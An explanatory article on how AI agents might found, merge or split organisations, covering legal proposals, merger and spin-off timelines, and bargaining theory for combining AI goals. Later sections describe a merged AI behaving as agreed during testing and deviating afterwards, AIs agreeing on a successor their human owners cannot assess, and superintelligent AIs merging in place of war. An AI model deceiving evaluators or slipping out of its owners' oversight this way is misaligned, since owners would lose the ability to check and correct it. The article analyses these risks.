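# How AI agents could merge, split and form new organisations, and how fast

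## What does it mean for AI agents to merge, split or found an organisation?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can take actions such as using software, spending money or making agreements. Groups of agents already divide large jobs among themselves. Economists, legal scholars and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen if such groups ran whole businesses. They are asking how the agents might set up new organisations, combine two into one or break one into several, and whether agents could do quickly what takes companies months today.

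Definitions of "agent" vary in breadth. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an international standard that would cover almost any automated system that senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal. A draft bill in the Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (dated 2 June 2026), is narrower, covering software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. "Predetermined" fits poorly with the systems that developers want to build. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is told only to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website and has to work out everything else.

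Most current agents run on a large language model. Training such a model produces its model weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained system. There can be hundreds of billions of them, saved in a file that whoever holds it can copy exactly. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and modify these "open-weight" models. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. The same weights can run as one instance or a hundred thousand, given enough compute (chips and electricity).

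"Copying an agent" is therefore ambiguous, as Arbel and colleagues point out. It can mean copying the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or both of these and the conversation so far. A copy of the weights alone shares the original's training but has no record of its instructions or conversation, while a full copy has both.

An AI-run organisation is a group of AI agents that holds resources and acts under common direction, whether or not the law recognises it. A legal entity is a person or body, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called most organisations legal fictions, meaning artificial constructs that let the law treat a group as an individual.

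### Alder and Birch

From here on, the example is two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Alder books freight. When a manufacturer needs forty pallets moved from Rotterdam to Chicago, Alder's agents find a carrier, agree a price and reserve the space. Birch prepares the customs paperwork for such shipments, and Alder is one of its customers. The companies are separate legal entities with different human owners, who have both handed the daily running to AI agents. Both companies started from the same open-weight model and trained it further on their own trade.

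| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Base model plus training on freight bookings | Same base model plus training on customs forms |
| Memory | Carriers' past prices, delays and habits | Past filings and the queries customs officers raised |
| Money | $2 million in the bank | $300,000 in the bank |
| Compute | A yearly lease on servers, enough for 400 instances | Servers by the hour, usually for 50 instances |
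| Contracts | With carriers, manufacturers and Birch | With importers, including Alder |
| Permissions | A freight broker's licence; logins to carriers' booking systems | A customs broker's licence; credentials for the customs filing system |
| Debts | A bank loan and unpaid carriers' invoices | A possible fine for a batch of wrong filings |

Only some of these holdings can be copied. Alder's weights and memory are files, and copying them takes almost no resources, but a copy of the bank balance would be a forgery. The licence belongs to the company named on it, and copying the software doesn't change the size of the loan.

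### Software, direction and law

A restructuring can happen at three layers. The software layer consists of weights, memory and running instances. The direction layer covers who decides, and towards what goal. The law layer covers who owns the assets, holds the contracts and owes the debts. One layer can change without the others changing, and much of the confusion about AIs "merging" comes from mixing them up.

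Suppose Alder's agents rent extra servers and start a thousand more instances to clear a backlog. This changes the software layer a lot but doesn't create a new company, because the owner, the goal and the loan stay the same. Something like this is already routine on a smaller scale. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that Arbel and colleagues mention, can direct up to 100 sub-agents, and nobody considers each one a separate business.

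Companies could also merge legally while their agents stay separate. If the owners of Alder and Birch signed a merger, one company would hold both bank accounts and be responsible for both sets of debts. The booking agents and customs agents could keep running unchanged, on separate servers with separate memories, for as long as the new owners liked.

The draft from the Delaware House of Representatives keeps the layers largely separate. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which has one owner and an AI agent as manager. The owner could retrain the agent without amending the company's operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of the agent's abilities and training stayed accurate. If the company lost its AI manager, the owner would have 30 days to appoint another and would run the business personally in the meantime. The owner could also transfer the entire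 interest to someone else by amending the company's papers. After all three changes, it would still be the same company, with the same debts. However, a court could dissolve an AIC that had gone 30 days without any AI agent, so the company would still depend on having one.

Direction is the hardest layer to observe. Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, so that one agent is any entity, or collection of entities, that acts to bring about a reasonably coherent set of aims. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, they will happily take the blame for one another, and the law should treat them as one.

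By that test, sharing weights does not determine whether instances are one agent. Alder's 400 instances would be two agents if half pursued the lowest price and half the fastest delivery, with nobody to arbitrate. Agents built on rival companies' models could be a single agent if they worked towards the same goal. Outsiders would find the test difficult to apply. They can count instances and look up company filings, but they have to infer goals from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

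### What each change would involve

Founding a new group is easy in software. Alder's agents could start fifty instances, give them a copy of the relevant memories and set them to booking warehouse space. At the direction layer, the group becomes a separate organisation once it has its own manager and goal. At the law layer, it remains a department of Alder, and Alder is responsible for its bills, until someone forms a legal entity. The Delaware draft would leave that step to people and ordinary companies. An AIC could not own another AIC, so Alder's agents could not use one such company to set up the next.

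A merger here means combining two agents or organisations under one direction, while a "legal merger" means two legal entities becoming one. In a merger between Alder and Birch, engineers might only give each company's agents access to the other's memory, or they might go as far as training a single model to do both jobs. Either way, it is a merger because one manager, or one agreed goal, now governs both the booking and the paperwork. The owners could arrange this without a legal merger by telling both sets of agents to obey a common coordinator while the two companies remain on the register. Birch would then still be liable for its possible fine, at least on paper. After a legal merger, the surviving company would be the successor, the organisation that takes over from the earlier ones, and would become liable for the fine.

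A split divides one agent or organisation into two or more that are directed separately. The layers differ most from one another in a split. If Birch split into an import business and an export business, each half could keep a complete copy of the weights and of the memory, which no human firm can do with its staff. But the $300,000 would have to be divided, each importer's contract would have to go to one half or the other, and the customs licence might not be divisible at all. A spin-off is a split in which a company turns part of its business into a separate company owned by the same shareholders.

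### Why firms exist at all

None of this explains why Alder and Birch would want to combine. Alder already pays Birch to file the forms, and the market seems to coordinate them well enough.

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why prices do not direct all labour and materials to where they are most useful, as economists of his day described. Inside a firm, a worker usually changes departments because someone orders him to, regardless of prices. Coase argued that firms coordinate work this way because using the market is costly. Buyers have to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Over a long period, they also cannot specify in advance exactly what they will need, so they would rather settle the limits now and the details later. A firm replaces many contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within those limits.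 The costs of dealing with outsiders, including finding them, bargaining, and writing and enforcing contracts, are now known as transaction costs.

That raises the opposite question of why there is not just one big firm, which Coase also considered. He thought that each additional activity eventually costs more to manage than the last, that managers who direct more things make worse use of them, and that a large firm may have to pay more for labour or other inputs. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or another firm.

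The rule is easy to apply to the example. Let *C*<sub>A</sub> be what it would cost Alder's managers to organise the customs work for one shipment, *C*<sub>B</sub> what it costs Birch's, and *T* the cost of dealing with each other across the market. Taking over Birch's work pays only if

*C*<sub>A</sub> − *C*<sub>B</sub> < *T*.

Suppose Birch charges Alder $10 for a job, and haggling and checking invoices cost another $2. Alder should take over the work if it can do it for less than $12, but keep buying from Birch if doing it in-house would cost $15.

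Coase's concept of the firm belongs to the direction layer. He called it a "combination" when one entrepreneur takes over organising transactions that two or more organised before, and "integration" when those transactions include ones the entrepreneurs used to make with one another. He did not mention a legal entity in either definition. A merger of Alder and Birch would be both, because Alder would stop buying from Birch and start directing the same work.

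Coase also saw that an invention can cut both kinds of cost at once. The telephone made it easier to manage a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier, so whether it made firms larger depended on which cost fell further. The same is true of AI agents, because agents that bargain cheaply lower *T* and agents that manage cheaply lower *C*<sub>A</sub>. Coase's theory identifies the costs to measure, but it does not by itself predict larger firms.

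Bringing work inside also creates costs, because the people who do it have their own goals. Jensen and Meckling defined these agency costs as the sum of what the principal (here, Alder's owner) spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the "residual loss" from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have wanted. For example, Alder's owner might pay for audits of the booking records, which is a monitoring cost. If the agents still choose more expensive carriers than she would have, the extra expense is residual loss.

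Whether AI agents would reduce these costs is a main point of dispute. Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers could design agents that have no inclination to shirk, which would make much supervision unnecessary. But they also stress that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimising, and they compare the problem to a contract that fails to cover every case. The second point weakens the first, because an owner who cannot tell what her agents are after has an agency cost even if they never slack off.

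### Where the idea comes from

The comparison between merging companies and merging AIs goes back at least to *trade or merge?*, a short post to the SL4 mailing list. In it, Dai (2008) argued that two AIs wishing to cooperate face the same choice as two corporations and might find merging far more attractive. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) pictured companies staffed entirely by future AIs that can do basically anything a human can, copy themselves and pool what they learn. He was only 25% sure that this was roughly right. The legal work is more recent. Arbel and colleagues proposed the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a legal entity owned by people and run by AIs. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented Delaware's plan to the public that July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Nay runs the company Norm Ai, and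 Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Copying weights, starting instances and replacing the model behind a business are already ordinary practice. The A-corp and the AIC are proposals for agents that exist or soon will. Agents that fuse their goals into one, or copies that return to a central system with everything they have learned intact, are conjecture about more capable systems.

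## How long do company mergers and separations take today, and why?

Large companies typically take about six months to complete a merger after signing the contract. Negotiating before signing and combining the businesses after completion take additional time. Whether AI-run organisations could merge much faster depends on what takes up this time.

Mergers and separations take time for four reasons. People have to process information, such as the other company's contracts. They have to get consent from owners, lenders, customers and officials. They have to wait out periods set by law, which last a fixed number of days even if the companies are ready sooner. And someone has to move people, computer systems and physical assets from one organisation to the other. Reducing one of these delays may not reduce the others. For example, reading contracts twice as fast doesn't shorten a 30-day statutory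 waiting period.

### Before the contract

Suppose that people run Alder and Birch, and that Alder wants to own its customs broker. Alder's managers first search for a broker to buy, comparing Birch with others on price and error rates. They then approach Birch's owner, and the two sides negotiate the price and who will bear which risks. Next, Alder inspects Birch, a step called due diligence. Its accountants check that the $300,000 is in the bank, while its lawyers read Birch's contracts with importers and try to estimate the fine for the wrong customs filings. If the fine looks large, the two sides renegotiate the price.

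Nearly all of this work is processing information. Buyers carry out due diligence because a seller knows its own business better than they do, and a buyer who skips it may inherit debts that it didn't account for in the price. Signing the contract also requires consent. Birch's owner can refuse at any price, and in a larger company the board has to agree. Companies rarely disclose when a search began, so published timings start when the parties sign or announce a deal.

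### From signing to closing

Signing binds both sides, but Birch still belongs to its old owner until closing, the day the money and ownership change hands. The contract makes closing depend on approvals that the parties don't yet have.

McKinsey's *Decoding deal delays* and a Boston Consulting Group study by Simon, Friedman and colleagues (2024) measure this interval for very large deals, while Sagalow and Shahbaz (2026), writing for S&P Global, measure it for American banks. Two law firms time only the deals that US competition authorities investigated in depth: Dechert, in *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) and *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), and Akin, in *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026).

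| Source | Period | Deals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Signing to closing | 808 closed deals over $5 billion, US and Europe, 2005–2024 | Median up 25%, from about 5 months to about 6.4 |
| Simon and colleagues | Signing to closing | Deals over $2 billion worldwide, 2018–2022 | Average up 11%, to 191 days |
| Sagalow and Shahbaz | Announcement to closing | US bank deals announced in 2025 and already closed by mid-January 2026 | Median 131 days, against 185 for 2024 |
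| Dechert | Announcement to end of investigation | 16 significant US investigations concluded in 2025 | Average 12.3 months, median 11.6 |
| Dechert | Announcement to end of investigation | 9 significant US investigations concluded in the first half of 2026 | Average 9.9 months, median 10.8 |
| Akin | Length of in-depth US investigation | Publicly disclosed cases that ended in the first half of 2026 | Average 9.1 months |

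The 6.4-month figure covers only completed deals by giant companies, since abandoned deals have no closing date. McKinsey found that the share of deals taking more than a year rose from 6% in 2005–2010 to 16% in 2020–2024. Simon and colleagues compared companies' forecasts in 175 documents from the day of announcement with what happened later, and found that about 40% of the deals missed the forecast date. Almost two-thirds of the late deals needed at least three more months. The most common reasons were regulation and complicated deal structures.

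The 131 days for banks is probably too low, because a deal announced as late as October 2025 was counted only if it closed quickly. But large bank deals did speed up. Among purchases of banks with more than $25 billion in assets, the six announced in 2021 took a median of 407 days, and the two from 2025 that had closed took a median of 142. Two more large deals were on course to close within six months. Federal regulators had made shorter timelines a priority, and it is hard to think of a change in the banks themselves over those four years that would explain the difference. These few deals are weak evidence, but they suggest that regulators determined much of how long a deal took.

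A deal may also need the consent of people other than officials. Shareholders often vote, which gives them a chance to stop a merger that suits the managers better than the owners. The vote is a defence against the agency costs that Jensen and Meckling described. Lenders and customers may also have a say. For example, Alder's bank lent to a freight company with no customs fines, and its loan contract might let it object if Alder is about to take on a fine through a merger.

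### The US premerger filing

US antitrust (competition) approval is the best documented. US law bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) before closing them. The two agencies share enforcement.

The duty to file depends mainly on size. Under the thresholds in Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*, a deal can be reportable if the buyer will hold more than $133.9 million of the seller's shares or assets. Up to $535.5 million, one party must generally also have assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million and another at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the parties' size doesn't matter. Some classes of deal are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent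 Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) cites an FTC analysis that puts reportable deals at around 15–20% of US deal activity. Alder and Birch would fall far below the threshold. Deals that don't have to be reported can still be illegal, and the agencies occasionally challenge them.

Once the filing is complete, the companies must usually wait 30 days before closing. The wait is 15 days for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to shareholders. The companies can ask for the wait to end early. If the agency wants to know more, it issues a "second request" for more documents and data. The companies then cannot close until they have substantially complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed. They often agree to wait longer. The agency can then let the deal through, negotiate a settlement or go to court.

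Second requests are rare. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported transactions and 41 second requests, or 2.1% of the deals in which the agencies could have issued one. In about nine cases out of ten, neither agency opened even an initial investigation. Filings rose to a preliminary 2,555 in fiscal 2026, according to *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026).

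How long merging companies must wait can depend on policy as well as law. The statutory wait stayed at 30 days from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2025, but companies could ask the agencies to end it early. In fiscal 2019 the agencies granted early termination in 1,107 of the 1,507 transactions in which companies requested it. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and granted none of the 780 requests made in fiscal 2023. After resuming in February 2025, they granted 265 of that fiscal year's 911 requests.

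A second request makes the delay much longer. The 16 investigations behind Dechert's 12.3 months ended in eight settlements, five lawsuits, two published explanations for closing the case and one abandoned deal. Many investigations end without any public statement, and those tend to be shorter. Akin found that they averaged 8.2 months in the first half of 2026, compared with 9.9 months for investigations whose outcome was announced. A lawsuit adds more time. The two merger cases that courts decided in 2025 took an average of 204 days. Dechert advises companies in a significant investigation to allow 10 months for the review, and another 6 to 12 months if they want to be able to fight in court.

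When an agency investigates a merger, the companies spend much of the time finding and handing over documents, and the agency spends it reading them, so the time goes to processing information at least as much as to waiting. To reduce this work, the DOJ announced in July 2026 that companies could again submit the most important material first (*Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process*). The department may then close the case without demanding the rest.

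The filing form has been in dispute for most of 2026, but the waiting periods have not changed. The FTC estimated that the old form took an average of 37 hours to prepare and that a longer one, in force from February 2025, took 68. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the longer form because the FTC had not shown that its benefits outweighed its costs. On 19 March an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. The old form came back at once, the law firm Reed Smith reported, although the FTC still accepts the longer one. By November the appeal was on hold until 31 December while the agencies considered what to do next, according to the National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*.

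A 30-day wait cannot by itself explain a median of 6.4 months, and even among deals worth $1 billion to $10 billion, only 2.7% drew a second request in fiscal 2025. McKinsey still names regulatory scrutiny as a primary cause of delay, and part of the explanation is that large companies need approval in several places. When the software company Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion, authorities in Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea reviewed the deal alongside the FTC.

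The official review period can also start months after companies first approach the regulator. In the EU, the first phase of a review lasts at most 35 working days if the companies offer remedies, such as selling a factory. Dechert found that companies in nine such cases in 2025 had spent an average of 10 months in discussions with the European Commission before they formally notified the deal. These were difficult cases, and nearly 90% of EU reviews followed a simplified route.

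### Why the law makes companies wait

Before 1976, American companies could close a merger before the authorities had examined it. The agencies then had to sue to undo it, while customers paid any higher prices in the meantime. Even when the government won, courts often would not break up the merged company, which by then might have dismissed staff, closed factories and dropped products. Supporters of the 1976 Act that introduced a waiting period compared breaking up a merged company to "trying to unscramble an omelet". The wait keeps the two companies separate during the review, so the agencies can challenge a merger before it becomes hard to undo.

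Merging companies must not start combining before the waiting period ends. In a $1.4 billion oil deal, EP Energy let its buyer and an affiliated company take over significant parts of its daily operations before then, and the companies agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty. The maximum penalty in fiscal 2025 was $53,088 for each day of violation. Companies may still plan, and McKinsey recommends "clean teams" that prepare the integration before closing.

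Two medical deals show what the rule is meant to catch. Edwards Lifesciences paid $115 million for JC Medical, which was testing a replacement heart valve. The price was just under the $119.5 million threshold then in force, and Edwards did not file. A day later it agreed to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only American rival at the same stage. The FTC challenged the second purchase before it closed, a court blocked it, and the companies abandoned it. The government also alleged that a $25 million investment promised to JC Medical's seller was part of the price, and that Edwards should therefore have reported the first purchase. In November 2026, Edwards and the seller agreed to pay a total of $12 million but denied breaking the law.

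### After closing

Closing transfers Birch to Alder in a day, but Birch's clerks still use their own software and report to their own manager. Integration combines the two companies by deciding who keeps which job, moving records from one system to another, and shutting down duplicates. For example, merging banks have to plan staffing and book specialised vendors to join their technology, as Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech that Sagalow and Shahbaz quote. Missing a vendor's slot can be expensive.

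The timings in the table exclude integration, which has no legal end date. They therefore understate how long two companies take to become one working organisation, and the table doesn't show by how much. Deals with more to combine may also take longer to close. Simon and colleagues found that, among 246 deals, those with larger announced "synergies", the gains companies expect from combining, took longer to close. But those deals also tend to be bigger and attract more scrutiny, so the link may have little to do with integration.

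### Spin-offs

One might expect a spin-off to be much quicker than a merger. The shares in the new company go to the existing shareholders, so there is no buyer to find and no price to agree. The new company usually takes its business as it stands, without a buyer's inspection, and the shareholders usually don't vote on the spin-off.

It isn't. The sample timetable in Wachtell Lipton's *Spin-Off Guide* (2026), a law firm's illustration for public companies, runs as follows:

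- **At least a month before the board's first approval:** a team decides which assets, debts and managers the new company will get.
- **Weeks 1–9 after approval:** lawyers draft the separation agreements, accountants prepare accounts for a company that has never had its own, and the parent files a registration document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.
- **Weeks 10–25:** the companies answer rounds of questions from the SEC, seek consent from contract partners and regulators, arrange loans and get the final approval of both boards.
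- **Weeks 26–29:** tax advisers give their opinion, and the shareholders receive their shares.

In total, the separation takes seven months or more. Much of that time goes to deciding what each company gets, which a merger can often avoid because the buyer takes everything. The SEC's review is needed because investors will soon own shares in a company with no public record. Checking that both companies can pay their debts protects creditors, because the parent could otherwise leave their loans with the weaker company.

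Tax law adds a delay for companies that want to split and merge in quick succession. A US spin-off can be tax-free. But if someone acquires at least half of either company within two years before or after the spin-off, the law presumes that the two steps were part of one plan, and the parent may owe tax. The exceptions are mainly for acquisitions that nobody had negotiated beforehand, and some require a wait of six months or a year after the spin-off.

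Investors seem to do better from quick spin-offs. McKinsey's *What it takes to make separations a competitive difference-maker* compares shareholders' returns over three years with a benchmark. The median return was 1.8% above the benchmark for companies that closed within seven months of the announcement, 0.8% below it for those that took 8 to 12 months, 4.3% below for 13 to 18 months, and 19.1% below for 19 months or longer. This doesn't prove that speed caused the difference. A business that shares few staff and systems with its parent is easier to separate and also more likely to do well alone, while a troubled business may separate slowly for the same reasons that it later does badly. McKinsey also doesn't give the number of spin-offs in each group.

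The same article links delays to slow board decisions. McKinsey surveyed people who had worked on spin-offs and other separations, and only 23% of the separations had no delays by the board. When the board decided late, 55% of separations finished late, compared with 11% when it decided on time. At one European chemical company, the supervisory board hesitated for months over costs and jobs. A potential buyer lost interest, and the whole company then became the target of a hostile takeover.

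The other difficulty is separating shared systems. The parent often keeps running payroll or computers for the new company under a "transitional service agreement", and 42% of respondents had struggled over the length and price of these agreements. The agreements let the companies separate legally before they separate their systems. If Birch divided into an import and an export business, the export business could become a separate company on Monday and still send its customs forms through the import business's system for a year.

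### Sorting the delays

The table below groups the stages by what takes up most of their time. The grouping is based on judgement rather than measurement, and several stages belong under more than one heading.

| Stage | Main cause of delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Search, negotiation and due diligence | Processing information | To find a good match, and to keep the buyer from overpaying or inheriting hidden debts |
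| Signing | Consent of owners or boards | To let each side refuse |
| Shareholder vote; lenders' and customers' approval | Consent | To protect people whose money or contracts are at stake |
| US premerger filing, no second request | Waiting period set by law | To let the agencies act while the companies are still separate |
| Second request; long EU review | Processing information, then consent | To test whether the merger would harm competition |
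| Closing | Little delay of its own | To transfer money and ownership |
| Integration | Moving people, systems and physical assets | To combine the work without interrupting it |
| Spin-off: dividing assets and debts | Processing information and consent | To leave two companies that can both survive |
| Spin-off: SEC review | Processing information, then consent | To inform the new company's investors |
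| Spin-off: transitional services | Moving people and systems | To keep the new company running until it has its own |

The stages overlap, so shortening one does not always shorten the whole deal. Suppose the companies need ten days to prepare their paperwork before they can file and begin the 30-day statutory wait. Arranging a shareholder vote takes 60 days and starts at the same time as the paperwork, so the deal closes on day 60. If the paperwork took an hour, the wait would end on day 30 instead of day 40, but the deal would still close on day 60.

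## How could two AI agents become one?

A company that buys another also takes on managers and staff with their own aims. Dai's 2008 post suggested that AIs, unlike companies, could avoid this problem by building a new AI with an agreed mixture of both sides' goals. This is conjecture about AIs whose goals someone can write down and inspect. Engineers already combine today's agents in other ways, by pooling their memories, averaging their model weights, training one model on what several have learned, or putting them under one manager.

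### Trade or merge

Two parties that would gain from cooperating can either trade or merge. If they trade, they keep incurring transaction costs, which Dai took to include opportunities missed because one side knows something the other doesn't. For example, Alder may know that a big customer is about to double its shipments, but hide this from Birch in case Birch raises its price. Birch then rents too few servers, and the customs forms go in late.

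A merger between two companies ends the bargaining between them but adds agency costs. These costs are permanent, because a manager who passes this year's audit may still put his own interests first next year.

Dai argued that two AIs could avoid such lasting costs by designing a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals. While building it, each would check that it had the agreed goal. They would then hand over all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would have to make only one check, on a system it helped to build. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

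AIs that can modify themselves could skip the third AI. Each could change its own goal to the agreed average, as long as someone (Dai suggested a trusted third party) could confirm that both had done so.

### Choosing the weight

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent with a utility function tries to make the expected number as high as possible. If Alder's function is *U*<sub>A</sub> and Birch's is *U*<sub>B</sub>, their successor would maximise the expected value of

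*wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>.

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. At *w* = 1 only Alder's goal counts, and at *w* = 0 only Birch's does.

Suppose that each company scores 4 on its own function if they stay apart. Together they can reach any pair of scores on the curve

*u*<sub>A</sub>² + *u*<sub>B</sub>² = 100,

which is a quarter of a circle with radius 10. At one end the successor does everything Alder's way, perhaps booking the cheapest carriers however bad their paperwork, so Alder scores 10 and Birch scores 0. At the other end it is the reverse. For a given *w*, the successor picks the point on the curve with the largest weighted sum, which is

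*u*<sub>A</sub> = 10*w* / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) and *u*<sub>B</sub> = 10(1 − *w*) / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

| *w* | Alder's score | Birch's score | Would both agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.43 | 9.70 | No, Alder does better alone |
| 0.4 | 5.55 | 8.32 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 7.07 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 8.32 | 5.55 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 9.70 | 2.43 | No, Birch does better alone |

Both companies beat their score of 4 only if *w* lies between about 0.30 and 0.70.

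There is a mathematical argument for the weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the group never goes against a unanimous preference, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) reaches the same formula for an AI built to act for two parties. It looks for Pareto optimal policies, which nobody can improve for one party without making the other worse off. When the parties share the same beliefs, these are exactly the policies that maximise a weighted sum for some choice of weights. The proof assumes that the AI can choose between two policies at random at the start.

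Neither result determines the weights *w*. As Critch pointed out, a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, and no one would expect two nations to agree on it. The parties therefore have to bargain over *w*.

The best-known solution comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. For Alder and Birch, that means making (*u*<sub>A</sub> − 4)(*u*<sub>B</sub> − 4) as large as possible. They do this by scoring 7.07 each, which means *w* = 0.5. If another freight company had offered Birch a deal worth 6, Birch would get more, because it would have less to lose by walking away. The product would then be (*u*<sub>A</sub> − 4)(*u*<sub>B</sub> − 6), which is largest when *w* is about 0.44, giving Alder about 6.25 and Birch about 7.81.

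Nash's solution also doesn't depend on the units each agent uses for utility. Birch could double every number in its utility function without changing any of its choices, but a *w* of 0.5 would then favour Birch. Nash's solution gives the same outcome with or without the doubling, and the companies can then work out which *w* produces it.

The rule gives each side a reason to lie, though. Birch gains by claiming to have an offer worth 6 even if it has none. If both companies claim they could score 8 alone, the merger fails, because no point on the curve gives both of them 8 (8² + 8² is 128, which is more than the curve's total of 100). They would each end up with 4 instead of 7.07. Critch listed honest reporting among the problems his method leaves open, and better calculation doesn't solve it by itself, because AIs that bargain skilfully may still not know whether to believe each other.

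An entry on the forum LessWrong, *values handshakes*, proposes a different rule for two superintelligent AIs that might otherwise go to war. They would merge and weight each one's goals by its strength, for instance its chance of winning. If both could predict the result of a war, fighting it would be pointless. But a rule like this gives each side a reason to build up its power to do harm before negotiations, so an arms race could bring back some of the waste of war.

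The formula can also be a clumsy way to carry out a bargain. Say Alder and Birch are dividing $100 and each values every dollar equally. At *w* = 0.51 the successor gives everything to Alder, and at *w* = 0.49 it gives everything to Birch. At exactly 0.5, every division scores the same, so the formula doesn't determine the split. Critch suggested adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the boundary of possible outcomes is curved and each weight picks out one point on it.

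### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs, but two businesses often disagree about what will happen. Critch's main result is that, when they disagree, the successor should judge how well a plan serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and shift weight over time towards the party that predicted better.

Suppose that Alder gives a dock strike a probability of 0.8 and Birch gives it 0.4, and they start with equal weights. The strike happens. The successor multiplies each weight by the probability that the party gave to the event, then rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1. Alder's new weight is

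(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3,

and Birch's is 1/3. The arithmetic is that of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, but here it also changes whose goal counts for more.

A good forecast earns Alder more influence over the successor's goals. This may seem odd, but Critch explained it as a bet that both parties want to make. If the curve of possible scores is the same with or without a strike, Alder scores 8.94 and Birch 4.47 after a strike. Without a strike, the weights become 1/4 and 3/4, and Alder scores 3.16 and Birch 9.49. By its own forecast, Alder expects 0.8 × 8.94 + 0.2 × 3.16, or about 7.79. Birch, by its own forecast, expects about 7.48. Both prefer the bet to the certain 7.07 they would get from fixed equal weights.

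Critch's own example is a cake that a robot must divide between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both would like the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each then expects 27 rather than the 20 from an even split. Critch proved that no robot with fixed weights can do this. Dai had suggested, in a closing note to an earlier post, that the merged AI average the two sides' beliefs as well as their goals. Such an AI would keep fixed weights, so it could not divide the cake in the way Alice and Bob prefer.

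The loser may regret the deal. If Alder wins a second bet at the same odds, its weight rises to 0.8 and Birch's score falls to 2.43, well below the 4 that Birch would get alone. Birch accepted that risk but would now like to leave. After a complete merger it can't, because it has handed over its assets. In a looser arrangement it could leave, so Alder should not have counted on the gains from winning the bet.

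The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that each side knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. If Birch expects no strike because its customs data show that the dockers' employer is still importing as usual, Alder ought to learn from the data instead of betting against Birch's forecast. Critch thought that parties might trade some of their weight for such information, but left the method to future work.

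*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) compares weights of this kind to equity, since some members would have a larger share in the merged mind's values than others. The comparison is fairly good, except that shareholders don't usually gain or lose shares according to how well they forecast.

### Checking the successor

Dai's case for merging depends on checking the new AI once, during construction. That check would be very hard with current technology. Engineers can't read a language model's goal from its weights, so they mostly infer it from behaviour, and tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. A successor could divide the benefits exactly as agreed throughout testing, then favour Alder's carriers the first time a port closes. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimising, and this applies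 equally to a jointly built agent.

Even a perfect check of the successor's goals would apply only to the day it was done. If the successor keeps learning from new shipments, its goals may change. Alder and Birch could freeze its weights, which would make it less useful, or repeat the check after each round of training. Repeated checks are a monitoring cost, one of the agency costs that the merger was supposed to remove. So how much the AIs save by merging depends on how much work these checks take and how reliable they are.

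Millidge expected AIs to be able to look at each other's source code and internal states, which might make deception between them essentially impossible. This is a guess about future tools, and such tools may not help the AIs' human owners. Dwarkesh expected the gap in knowledge between managers and owners to widen, because AI managers would suddenly know everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now. Two AIs might then be satisfied with a successor that neither owner could assess.

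The handover is risky too. If Alder transfers its $2 million to a successor that Birch secretly controls, Alder may never get it back. The parties could transfer assets in small instalments and check after each one, which limits the loss without eliminating it.

### Merging without a formula

The more basic objection to Dai's scheme is that present AI agents don't have explicit utility functions, so there is no *U*<sub>A</sub> to put into the formula. A language model has tendencies from its training, and most of its goals for a particular job come from written instructions. Dai saw part of this difficulty in 2008. He had argued against treating intelligence as nothing more than optimisation, and he replied that an AI might first settle the goals that don't fit this picture and then optimise for the rest.

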